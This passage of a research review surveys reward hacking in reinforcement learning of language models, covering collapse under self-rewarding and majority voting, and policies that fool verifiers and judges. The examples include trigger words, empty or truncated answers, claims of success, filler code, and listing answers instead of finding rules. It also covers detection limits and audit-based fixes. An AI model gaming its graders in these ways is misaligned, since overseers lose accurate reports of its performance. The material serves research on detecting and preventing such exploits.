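They also trained on each of 25 problems separately, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more certain of the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. In the two corrections, the sampled answer with the highest reward was usually right even when the model still preferred a wrong one, so the model could already produce the correct answer.

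Models differ in how often their most common answer is correct, so He and colleagues propose testing a model by how long it takes to collapse. Their Model Collapse Step is the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Across seven models, later collapse was associated with larger gains from ordinary training with an answer key. OLMo-2-7B collapsed at step 34 and gained 0.42 points on AIME 2024 from ordinary training, while Qwen3-8B-Base collapsed at step 383 and gained 17.08. The collapse test used less than a fifth as many tokens as the training runs whose gains it was meant to predict, and it predicted those gains better than pass@k did.

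Seven models from three families are too few to establish a general rule. The paper also states that the test requires no correctness labels. This is true of the training, but finding the collapse step depends on reward accuracy, which compares each reward with the answer key. Developers would need another sign of collapse to avoid using labels. A jump in agreement is one candidate, but on a small set it can also mean that a run has settled safely.

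### A favourable theory with a different measure of success

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, they prove that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model, whose influence shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. They reward each whole response with the log-probability the current policy gives it, and in each round they compute the KL penalty relative to that same policy.

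With a penalty coefficient of 1, an exact update squares the probability of every response and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a prompt has three possible responses with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, the first rises to 47%, 61%, 83% and 98% over four rounds. This is sharpening again, and it happens in the same way if the first response is wrong.

The theory measures a poor start by the policy condition number,

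κ = average over prompts of 1 / (probability of the most likely response)

A large κ means that the policy has little confidence in any single response. Long responses make it enormous. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, κ is about 38,000. For the hardest cases, Fu and colleagues prove that a single round fails on a share of prompts at least proportional to

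√(κ · log(size of the model class) / n)

up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of training examples. A prompt counts as a failure if the new policy gives its own most likely response a probability of 50% or less. A policy that gives a wrong response 98% therefore counts as a success. The theorem shows that repeated rounds can make an uncertain model confident, which the experiments on single problems also found. It doesn't show that the model becomes more accurate.

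The assumptions also rule out much of what went wrong in the long runs. Fu and colleagues assume that the model class contains the ideal sharpened policy, and that in every round the top response keeps a minimum probability and a clear lead over the next. In the collapsed runs, updates on some questions changed the model's top answers to others, so an answer with a clear early lead did not always stay on top. The theory also covers only log-probability rewards, whereas Shafayat and colleagues used votes on final answers, and the self-rewarding models of Yuan and colleagues wrote out grades for their responses. A model can give its highest grade to a response it was unlikely to write, so the theorem doesn't directly explain why written self-grading works.

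### Runs that avoid or delay collapse

Shafayat and colleagues made majority-vote training much more stable by taking the votes once from the original model, storing them as labels and training against those. The model performed about as well as it did with Self-Rewarded Training at its best. A model that answers 7 to every question no longer earns the full reward, because its answer matches only the stored labels that are 7. However, the original model's mistakes remain in the labels.

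Freezing a scorer is different from freezing labels because a stored label rewards one final result per question, while a frozen scorer also has to grade unfamiliar text that the policy learns to write. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy exploited a frozen self-certainty scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed with the policy lasted 150. Fixed labels can also fail if the answers are stale. He and colleagues sampled answers to 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 updates using those answers and votes, and the policy's accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero.

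Training on easier problems also helps. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO-17k for three passes without reward hacking, and reached accuracy comparable to training on the full set with the answer key. They chose the problems either by how often the original model was right, which requires labels, or by the share of its answers that agreed, which doesn't. Like any confidence filter, selecting by agreement keeps problems on which the model makes the same mistake every time.

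Another approach, used in *Co-rewarding* (2025), is to take votes on both a question and a rephrased version of it. In tests with three Qwen models on MATH, the accuracy of these votes stayed stable, while the accuracy of ordinary majority voting fell sharply. Rephrasing can expose errors that depend on wording. But a policy that gives the same answer to everything still matches the majority in both votes, so the method still rewards such a policy, though it makes it harder to reach.

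Other methods reduce the influence of doubtful votes. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes RESTRAIN, which weights labels by their support and penalises low-confidence responses, and SPINE, which updates only the tokens where the policy was most uncertain. The paper's own method rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. The method in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* makes smaller updates where a few different samples could have changed the vote. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. This improvement comes from limiting the effects of sampling error, so a wrong answer with a large majority can still be treated as a reliable label.

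Gupta and Joshi conclude in their review that methods with no external signal can delay collapse but cannot correct a consistently wrong consensus. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) still treats when label-free training works as an open question. The most dependable safeguard so far is to use a few labels to decide when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO-17k, about 174 problems, and found that accuracy on this sample peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets. Stopping there keeps most of the gain from sharpening, even though the policy never trains on the labels.

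## How policies learn to exploit a learned verifier

If a policy answers 7 to every problem, a majority vote gives it full reward, but a separate verifier would reject most of those answers. Separate verifiers also make errors, though, and the policy can learn to exploit them during training. When this happens, the scores in each group still differ and the updates keep their usual size, but wrong answers get the highest scores.

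### Error rates and the strength of the signal

Suppose a share c of the policy's answers is correct. The verifier accepts wrong answers at its false positive rate (FPR) and rejects correct ones at its false negative rate (FNR), so the average reward is

FPR · (1 − c) + (1 − FNR) · c = FPR + J · c

where J = 1 − FPR − FNR. Statisticians call J Youden's index. Every answer gets the first term on average, right or wrong, so subtracting the group's mean score removes it. What remains is the true reward multiplied by J. As Gupta and Joshi note in their review of 58 studies of verifier errors, GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds a further factor.

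The equation also works for an ORM that outputs a probability. FPR then becomes the average score of wrong answers, and J becomes the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong answers.

Gupta and Joshi report a test by Cai and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so

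J = 1 − 0.336 − 0.162 = 0.502

If the policy's accuracy rises by ten points, the average reward rises by only about five.

A trained reward model can have a similar J but make very different mistakes. In another test in the same review, AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.588. The wrong answers were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a policy's own mistakes.

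J is closely related to the generation-verification gap. For a single question,

gap = J · c(1 − c) / average reward

The verifier that accepted 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. With c = 0.4 and an average reward of 0.5, the formula gives the same 24-point gap as before.

If errors occur at random, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts slower learning when J is positive, no learning when it is zero and collapse when it is negative. Some experiments fit this well. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, which gave an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500. It reached 75.85% when all the rewards were correct and learned nothing when half of them were reversed.

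Other results in the review fit J less well, so it is only a rough guide even when the errors are random. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In a code-generation experiment with J fixed at 0.3, training with a verifier that made mostly false positives led to a final score of 14.6, compared with 16.0 for one that made mostly false negatives. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from true ones, and researchers still disagree about why.

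### Errors that the policy can reproduce

J also depends on which model wrote the answers being graded. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of a verifier that, like an ORM, had no reference answers. As the model writing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejected fell from 68% to 17%. At 17%, J can be at most 0.17, even if the verifier accepts every correct answer.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random verifier errors from systematic ones. The probability of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The probability of a systematic error also depends on the question or the wording of the answer, as when a verifier accepts any answer that contains a certain word. Random error rates stay the same throughout training, but systematic error rates can change because the policy can learn to avoid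 or produce the feature that triggers them. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

An exploitable error can do great damage even when J is close to 1. Suppose a policy answers a hard question correctly once in 1,000 attempts. One verifier makes random errors at the rates that Cai and colleagues found. Another accepts the correct answer and ten wrong answers that share a feature, and rejects the other 989. As in the earlier opening-phrase example, each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate.

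| | Random errors | One exploitable error |
|---|---|---|
| J at the start | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Accuracy at the start | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Accuracy after twelve rounds | 98% | 9% |
| Average reward after twelve rounds | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The random verifier multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.838/0.336, or about 2.5, in every round. With the other verifier, eleven kinds of accepted answer remain after the first round. The average reward is then perfect, but only one of the eleven kinds is correct, and the verifier rewards it no more than the others.

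The same feature would do little harm on an easy question. If the policy were right 40% of the time and produced the feature 1% of the time, 40 of every 41 accepted answers would be correct. On the hard question, a group of eight sampled answers has a 7.7% chance of containing the feature but only a 0.8% chance of containing a correct answer, so the policy is likely to get its first reward for the exploit.

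### Injecting errors into an exact checker

Egashira and colleagues tested the distinction on sums of several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with a rule-based checker to which they had deliberately added errors, and used the original checker to measure the true reward. The results therefore concern an altered rule rather than a learned verifier, but the researchers could control which errors the policy encountered. The table combines their descriptions with accuracy figures from Gupta and Joshi.

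| Error added to the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or negatives | Mostly a delay |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | A delay, while the policy drops the format |
| Accepts answers close to the right number | A plateau below normal accuracy |
| Accepts any answer containing a polite opening word | A plateau at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing the word "python" | Collapse to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for the exact checker |

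When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then got a reward of 1, so the policy had little to learn from, as with the lenient checks in the access-rule task.

The two trigger words had very different effects because the policy learned the style of writing that tends to go with each word, rather than just inserting the word into its usual answers. After the polite word, the policy wrote ordinary arithmetic, most of it correct. With the programming word, it wrote something like a Python program, followed by an invented output. Training rewarded this as much as a correct calculation, and the policy lost the ability to do the sums.

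The fall in accuracy followed the product of how often the policy produced the trigger at the start and how large an advantage answers with the trigger received. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. A wrong answer with such a trigger earns 0.5 on average, so it can beat an honest attempt only on questions that the policy usually gets wrong.

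The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. A checker that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right number could cause a collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides caused only a plateau, even though it accepted more wrong answers. This is probably because aiming for the right number is still safest when the checker accepts errors on both sides, but a one-sided checker rewards the policy for aiming away from it.

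Policies don't exploit every systematic error. Gupta and Joshi report a run in which programming tests accepted some wrong programs. The training reward was 8.37 points too high, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. Chance also matters when a policy has to discover for itself what triggers the error. Five of ten otherwise similar runs against a language-model judge on MATH problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers.

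### Reward and distance from the starting policy

Researchers studied this divergence in preference reward models before they studied it in verifiers of correctness. The best-known work is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Human judges would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the reference reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of responses, then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored those policies with the large one.

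At first both rewards rose. As the policy moved further from its starting point, the small model's score kept rising, but the reference reward peaked and then fell. The researchers measured distance as d = √KL and fitted two curves to the gain in reference reward:

- d(α − βd) for choosing the highest-scoring of n samples;
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes how quickly the reference reward rises at first, and β how quickly the reward model's errors cancel that rise. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 samples, and the gain falls back to zero at d = 4. Halving β doubles both the maximum gain and the value of d at which it occurs.

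Optimising against larger reward models produced a higher peak in reference reward and a smaller decline afterwards. A KL penalty did not raise the reference reward that a policy reached at a given distance from the initial policy, so its effect was much like that of stopping training early.

Later results have been less uniform. Razin and colleagues found that how fast the policy climbs depends on reward variance as well as the reward model's accuracy. Egashira and colleagues used rewards of 0 or 1 instead of continuous scores, and their results ranged from a short delay to complete collapse, depending on which wrong answers the verifier accepted. It is therefore reasonable to expect a smooth curve with one peak from a preference model with many small errors, but a verifier with one large, easily triggered error can fail much more suddenly.

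### A more accurate verifier that was easier to fool

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tracked such a failure in mathematics. Their verifiers compare each answer with a reference answer, which is an easier task than an ORM's. A rule-based program checks each answer first, and a language model rechecks any that the program rejects. This recheck is useful because the rules almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones, often because of an unusual format.

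The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 55.0% accuracy on six benchmarks when trained with the rules alone. Adding an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter language model as the second checker raised this to 57.3%.

The team then fine-tuned the second checker. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, this raised the share of correct answers it recognised from 49% to 62%, and the share of its accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%. But a policy trained with it reached a best average accuracy of only 55.6%. The training reward closely followed a reference reward from GPT-4o for about 450 steps and then shot up, while the reference reward fell steeply towards the end of the run. The policy had learned to submit a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text.

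To see how common this weakness was, Huang and colleagues paired 471 problems with thirteen kinds of text that contained no solution. A misleading opening fooled their verifier 35.0% of the time after fine-tuning, up from 21.7% before. This suggests that the extra training examples taught the verifier more about ordinary answers than about strange ones.

Larger models generally accepted fewer false answers, but training for mathematics seemed to make models accept more. The mathematical version of Qwen2.5-72B accepted 12.0% of the false answers on average, compared with 1.2% for the general version.

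The safest verifiers in this test were discriminative, meaning they gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify, accepted at most 1.1% of the answers in any of the six main categories. During a training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference reward, and the policy did not collapse. Huang and colleagues suggest that misleading text can influence a verifier through its written reasoning, and that training on simple verdicts teaches a model to ignore irrelevant wording.

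This is encouraging for ORMs, which usually output a score directly. But xVerify also had different training data from the team's own verifier, so the form of the verdict may not explain the whole difference. xVerify was also given the reference answer. An ORM has to judge the result without one, which gives a persuasive wrong answer a better chance of scoring well.

A run without reward hacking doesn't prove the verifier is sound. Before fine-tuning, the language model used as the second checker accepted more than 20% of the false answers in several categories, yet the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suspect the policy wasn't strong enough to find it.

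### Prompted judges and the wording of their instructions

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports the most extreme case in Gupta and Joshi's review. It found that some language-model judges accept a response that announces a line of reasoning and then stops. When a policy trained on the verdicts of one such judge, 94.26% of its outputs became the same opening phrase with no reasoning after it.

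On average, Llama-3-70B accepted this sort of text 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. These judges are all fairly large, and according to the review, size doesn't reliably make a judge safer.

Simonds and Lopez examined how much the judge's instructions matter. In their Countdown puzzles, the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen 2.5 7B served as both policy and judge, but training updated only the policy. The judge received no reference solution and only the part of the policy's output marked as the answer, so the policy couldn't include an argument for its answer.

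In one experiment, a judge graded the policy's answers under one of four prompts, ranging from simple to very explicit. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Later, the policy learned to exploit the three less explicit prompts. The judge began accepting many more wrong answers, and its average reward diverged from the true reward. The policy did not learn to exploit the most explicit prompt, and performance with that prompt rose by about 20%, roughly as much as with an exact checker.

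Simonds and Lopez used outside information to develop the successful prompt. They revised their prompts to reduce false positives, which requires knowing which accepted answers are wrong. A program can identify these for Countdown puzzles, but on a task without a checker, it would have been much harder to tell which prompt was safe.

Simonds and Lopez's experiment with simple integrals looked more like the case of random errors. The judge's false positive and false negative rates were each about 10%, which gives a J of about 0.8, and the policy kept improving, although the false positive rate gradually increased. In other runs, GPT-4o was a more robust judge and was less sensitive to the wording of its prompt. They leave open whether stronger models will improve faster at exploiting judges or at catching exploits.

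### A process reward model used as an outcome reward

Policies can also exploit a process reward model (PRM), which grades every step of an answer. To use a PRM in place of an ORM, developers must combine its step scores into one score for the whole answer, usually by taking the lowest or multiplying them together. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that policies trained this way could earn higher and higher PRM scores without getting more answers right. Gupta and Joshi report that the GSM8K accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

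Multiplying the step scores favours short solutions, just as the probability reward favoured short answers. Using the lowest step score avoids this, but a single bias in the PRM can then determine the score of the whole answer.

Agrawal and colleagues also found that the PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the harder DAPO problems, where many correct solutions received low scores. A developer who checked the PRM only on MATH-500 would have trusted it too much as a reward for the harder set.

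One partial defence is to compare PRM scores within each group instead of maximising the raw totals. This comes with a proof that a habit has no effect on training if it shifts or rescales all of a group's scores equally. But GRPO's normal calculation already cancels such changes when each answer gets one score. The proof also doesn't cover the usual case, in which an exploit starts in a few answers and raises their scores above the others.

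A PRM may partly reward style. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of a policy's gain in PRM score disappeared after researchers rephrased its responses.

### Self-praise and an overwhelmed judge

Developers have met the same problems in larger systems. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a language model to predict what a computer system would return after an agent's action, such as the output of a terminal command. A language-model judge scored each prediction on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency. These scores had nine times the weight of a second, rule-based reward.

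The policy learned to state that an operation had succeeded and that every field was correctly filled in. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the scores without making the predictions more accurate. The claims of success are particularly hard to catch here because real software also reports success.

The team kept the rule-based checks as an anchor and told the judge to require exact matches wherever the right output was fully determined. They also showed the judge only the predicted output, so the policy's reasoning couldn't influence the judge. These measures work best when there is a definite right output for comparison.

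*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar incident with an agent that performs tasks in simulated phone apps. The verifier compares the agent's actions with a reference solution, using exact checks for details such as an email's identifier and a language-model judge for free text. In search tasks, the verifier checks only the agent's final message, so its result depends almost entirely on the judge.

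During reinforcement learning, the agent began to fill this message with increasingly complex code. One published example contains no meaningful answer, but the judge accepted it. In follow-up experiments, the researchers added a general check on the message's style, which stopped the exploit.

The published verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded attempts. Those attempts came from running various models on the tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how the verifier would grade an agent trained against it. The first version might also have scored well on such a test, because few agents would write a message full of meaningless code without having trained against the verifier.

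### Exploiting a program that makes no mistakes

These failures also occur with verifiers that aren't learned. In the access-rule task, policies learned to exploit simple programs that didn't penalise irrelevant features. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example, in which the program runs as written but checks too little.

Each task describes a set of trains, some going east and some west. The model has to find a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." A program applies the model's rule to the trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. But a model can pass this test by listing which trains go east, without finding any pattern.

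Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model were trained for about 500 steps each, one with the ordinary check and the other with a stricter check that renames the trains and cars before applying the rule. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names doesn't.

When the model trained with the ordinary check, the ordinary and stricter rewards rose together until about step 250. The ordinary reward then kept rising while the stricter one levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When the model trained with the stricter check, the gap stayed close to zero. The program made no calculation errors in either run, but the ordinary check didn't test the property that the developers wanted.

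Helff and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in finished models. Olmo 3 32B never used it in 1,000 tasks, while Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning, used it 13 times. Together, the models tested used 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. This fits the calculation for hard questions, where an exploit has few correct answers to compete with. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at low reasoning effort but more than 80 at high effort.

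The researchers could write a stricter rule here because they could state exactly what a genuine solution must do. Developers often use an ORM because they can't write such a rule. A wrong answer may then pass because the check is incomplete or because the ORM made an error, and developers may not know which.

### When the verifier labels the new answers

Retraining a verifier on its own rounded labels can raise its scores for an exploit, whereas a frozen verifier keeps accepting the exploit at the same score. Suppose an ORM gives wrong answers with a certain feature a 0.95 probability of being correct. A confidence filter would keep these answers with their labels rounded to 1, and retraining on them would raise their scores slightly further.

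The policy also changes the mix of training examples. At first, the feature may appear in only 1% of answers, so the wrong labels on those answers have little influence. As the policy learns to produce the feature, more of the ORM's new training data contains it. Each of these examples confirms the error, and if the developers test the ORM against its own labels, its accuracy will appear perfect.

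A few true labels may not be enough to reverse this. Suppose the ORM can't distinguish between answers that share the feature, and people correct 20 of the 100 labels it gave them. Full retraining on this mixture lowers the probability it assigns to these answers being right from 0.95 to 0.80. The ORM still accepts them, so in the next round it labels the uncorrected ones as right again. To make the ORM reject these answers within one round, people would have to correct more than half of the labels.

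Retraining could also help. Smoothing may lower the scores of answers with the feature if they resemble many answers that the ORM rejects. A scorer that changes with the policy may also be harder to exploit, which could explain why the changing self-certainty scorer outlasted the frozen one.

The experiments above don't test this directly. Simonds and Lopez kept their judge fixed. When their policy stopped improving on integration problems, they suspected that the judge had become the limit and proposed training the two together. That might remove the limit, but it could also train the judge on its own mistakes. Yuan and colleagues updated the judge and the policy together, but they didn't look for reward hacking.

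The closest evidence is that the long majority-voting runs, in which the policy produced its own labels, collapsed. But a vote has no parameters, so we can't tell from those runs what happens inside a retrained ORM. Huang and colleagues' verifier became easier to fool even though they had fine-tuned it on labelled data, which is another reason for caution.

A direct test would start three runs from the same policy and ORM. The first would freeze the ORM, the second would retrain it on its own labels, and the third would retrain it on true labels for the same answers. If self-training reinforces the ORM's acceptance of exploits, the false positive rate on the policy's new answers should rise fastest in the second run. Comparing the second and third runs would show how much of that rise comes from the ORM's labels and how much from retraining itself.

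## Auditing a training run with correctness labels from outside

When a verifier returns 0 or 1, the average training reward is the share of answers it accepts, including wrong ones. Suppose a verifier never rejects a correct answer and accepts 80% of a policy's answers, but 30% of the accepted answers are wrong. The policy is then right 56% of the time. Later in training, the verifier accepts 90% of answers, and 40% of those are wrong. The average reward has risen from 0.8 to 0.9, but accuracy has fallen to 54%.

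Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Verma's rewards come from programs rather than learned verifiers, but with either kind, developers can see the accuracy drop only if they also measure a reference reward.

### When the wrongly accepted share grows

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how this happens. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check supplies the reward.) They assume a fixed verifier that returns 0 or 1 and accepts every correct answer. Every answer is therefore correct, wrongly accepted or rejected. If p is the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q is the wrong share of those, accuracy is p(1 − q), and it falls whenever

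p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more answers overall. Under exact gradient ascent, the reward never falls, so any loss of accuracy coincides with a rising reward.

Whether q grows depends on how the three kinds of answer share the policy's parameters. Let s be the gradient of the log-probability of one kind of answer, which is the direction that makes it more probable fastest. Writing C for correct, W for wrongly accepted and R for rejected, q grows exactly when

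(s_W − s_C) · (s_C − s_R) + q · |s_W − s_C|² > 0

The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. The second term is never negative, and it increases with q because wrongly accepted answers contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share.

In a simulated task with eight prompts and 48 possible answers each, Moya and colleagues set the first term to −1 and |s_W − s_C|² to 4. With these values, the wrong share should grow at the start only if it is above 25%. When it started at 10%, accuracy rose throughout. At 30%, accuracy rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout. They then kept the starting share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Accuracy kept rising with the first term at −3 but soon began to fall with it at +1, even though both runs started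 with the same number of errors in the accepted answers.

The simplest case has one question with one answer of each kind, and a separate parameter for each answer. The logarithm of the ratio of wrong to correct answers then grows at a rate of

(1 − p) · (probability of the wrong answer − probability of the correct answer)

When two accepted answers earn the same reward, gradient updates still increase the proportion of the more common one relative to the other. The earlier example with eleven kinds of accepted answer kept their proportions fixed because each round multiplied frequencies by acceptance rates. Gradient updates could therefore have reduced accuracy below 9%.

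### What the training record leaves out

Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor using only the record of a training run can guarantee to detect wrongly accepted answers, even if developers save every prompt, answer, verdict, gradient and set of parameters. The proof compares two possible answer keys. Under one, every accepted answer is correct, and under the other, some are wrong. Training doesn't use the key, so with the same random numbers both cases produce the same record. The monitor therefore raises an alarm in both cases or in neither, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

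Knowing that the verifier makes errors doesn't reveal which answers it misjudged. Swapping "correct" and "wrong" for every accepted answer in an answer key produces a second key that also fits the verifier's verdicts. A monitor that labels an accepted answer correctly under one key labels it incorrectly under the other, so its error rate on that answer must be at least 50% under one of them.

The same swap rules out any guarantee that an update will remove wrong answers without losing correct ones, because an update that removes only wrong answers under one key removes only correct answers under the other. A KL penalty can't provide this guarantee either, though it does limit the change in the frequency of wrongly accepted answers to at most √(KL/2). A KL divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to ten percentage points, and a divergence of 2 allows any change up to the full 100.

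These results concern what can be guaranteed when any answer key that fits the verdicts is possible, even an absurd one. Anyone who can do arithmetic knows that 7 is not the answer to most problems, which rules out most of the keys under which always answering 7 does well. Warning signs such as repeated text can therefore work in practice, but they depend on people's knowledge of the task, which recording more of the verifier's scores would not replace.

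The assumptions matter more for an ORM than for the rule-based check in the experiments. They require a fixed verifier, which excludes an ORM that developers retrain during the run. Real ORMs also reject some correct answers. The impossibility results still hold in that case, because false negatives only add possible keys. But if the policy stops producing correct answers that the ORM rejects, accuracy can fall even while wrongly accepted answers become rarer. The growth condition also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

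### Correcting the update with audited answers

Moya and colleagues use "audit" to mean obtaining the true label of an accepted answer. Their correction uses audits to estimate h, the gradient of the probability of a wrongly accepted answer, and subtracts part of it from the reward gradient g:

update = g − λ · (h − (g · h / |g|²) · g)

The expression in brackets is the part of h perpendicular to g, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Because the correction is perpendicular to g, the acceptance rate initially grows as fast as it would without it. Wrongly accepted answers become less frequent when λ times the squared length of the bracketed part exceeds g · h, the rate at which ordinary training makes them more common. Correct answers must then become more frequent, since the acceptance rate is still growing.

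Developers needn't audit every accepted answer. If they audit a random quarter, the program multiplies by four the weight of each wrong answer it finds. The estimate of h is then right on average, though noisier than one from a full audit.

The team tested this on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a lookup table. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve digits in the answer. Every prompt contained a hint that ended in the right two digits but was otherwise wrong, so copying it earned the full reward. The model first learned from a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers the verifier rejects. It then trained with GRPO for 20 rounds on 320 sampled answers. The results table gives percentages on test prompts, averaged over five runs.

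| Training | Accepted | Correct | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 30.5 | none |
| GRPO alone | 99.4 | 2.2 | none |
| GRPO with the correction, every accepted answer audited | 98.9 | 97.2 | 293 |
| GRPO with the correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 | 72 |

Subtracting all of h, without the right-angle step, worked about as well in the end and reached 96.1% with a quarter of accepted answers audited. The right-angle version improved faster, reaching 85.0% accuracy after five rounds with full auditing, compared with 65.6% for subtracting all of h. Both versions have a minimum step size, so they can change the policy even when all the verifier's scores in a group are identical.

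This was an easy case because the model made one kind of exploitable error, and 72 exact labels were enough to describe it. An ORM with many different errors would probably need far more. Auditing every accepted answer in effect gives the program an answer key, because it already treats rejected answers as wrong. In a simulated task with a small neural network, when a fixed set of audits covered few of the wrong answers, the correction left most of them in place. The audited labels also become training data, so developers need separate labels to measure the result.

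### A panel of models as the auditor

Human labels are expensive for long answers, so some researchers use stronger models instead. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. A prompted judge graded each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. The judge was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or GPT-OSS-120B (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but training never used its grades.

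Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last check, weighted them by value, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed a similar rise under the weak judge in medicine. An ordinary test of the judge before training would have given little warning, because on the original policy's medical answers GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and wrongly credited only 10.3%.

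Part of the rise in the rejected share may come from fewer real improvements rather than more errors. If every period has 40 wrong credits while the number of right ones falls from 60 to 20, the rejected share rises from 40% to 67%. But the policy trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge kept nearly all of its gain. A language model graded this benchmark too, but it was not part of the panel.

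The panel was hardly more accurate than the strong training judge it was auditing, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with about 3,200 expert labels in each field, using macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to agreement on passes and on fails. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, while the judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science.

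The team treats its rates as lower bounds because a criterion counts only if all three panel members reject it. But unanimous rejections matched the experts no better than single members did, so we can't assume they are almost always right, as a lower bound would require. The three models' opinions also aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. The gap was large and growing, so the panel is good evidence that the weak judge failed, but it is poor evidence of how often the strong judge was wrong.

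The rubrics were a separate problem. After training with the strong medical judge, the panel's models were shown answers from the trained policy and the original model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts; without it, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward including something, so even a verifier that applied them perfectly would have favoured many of these answers. Developers should therefore audit for the property they want, even if the verifier checks something narrower.

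Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that requires no panel. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. In all four main runs, this difference reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel reward's peak, while the training reward kept rising to the end or close to it. This result is consistent with the impossibility results, which don't rule out a monitor that works on particular tasks. But the team needed the panel to find out that the signal worked, and an ORM has no written rubric to put in the prompt.

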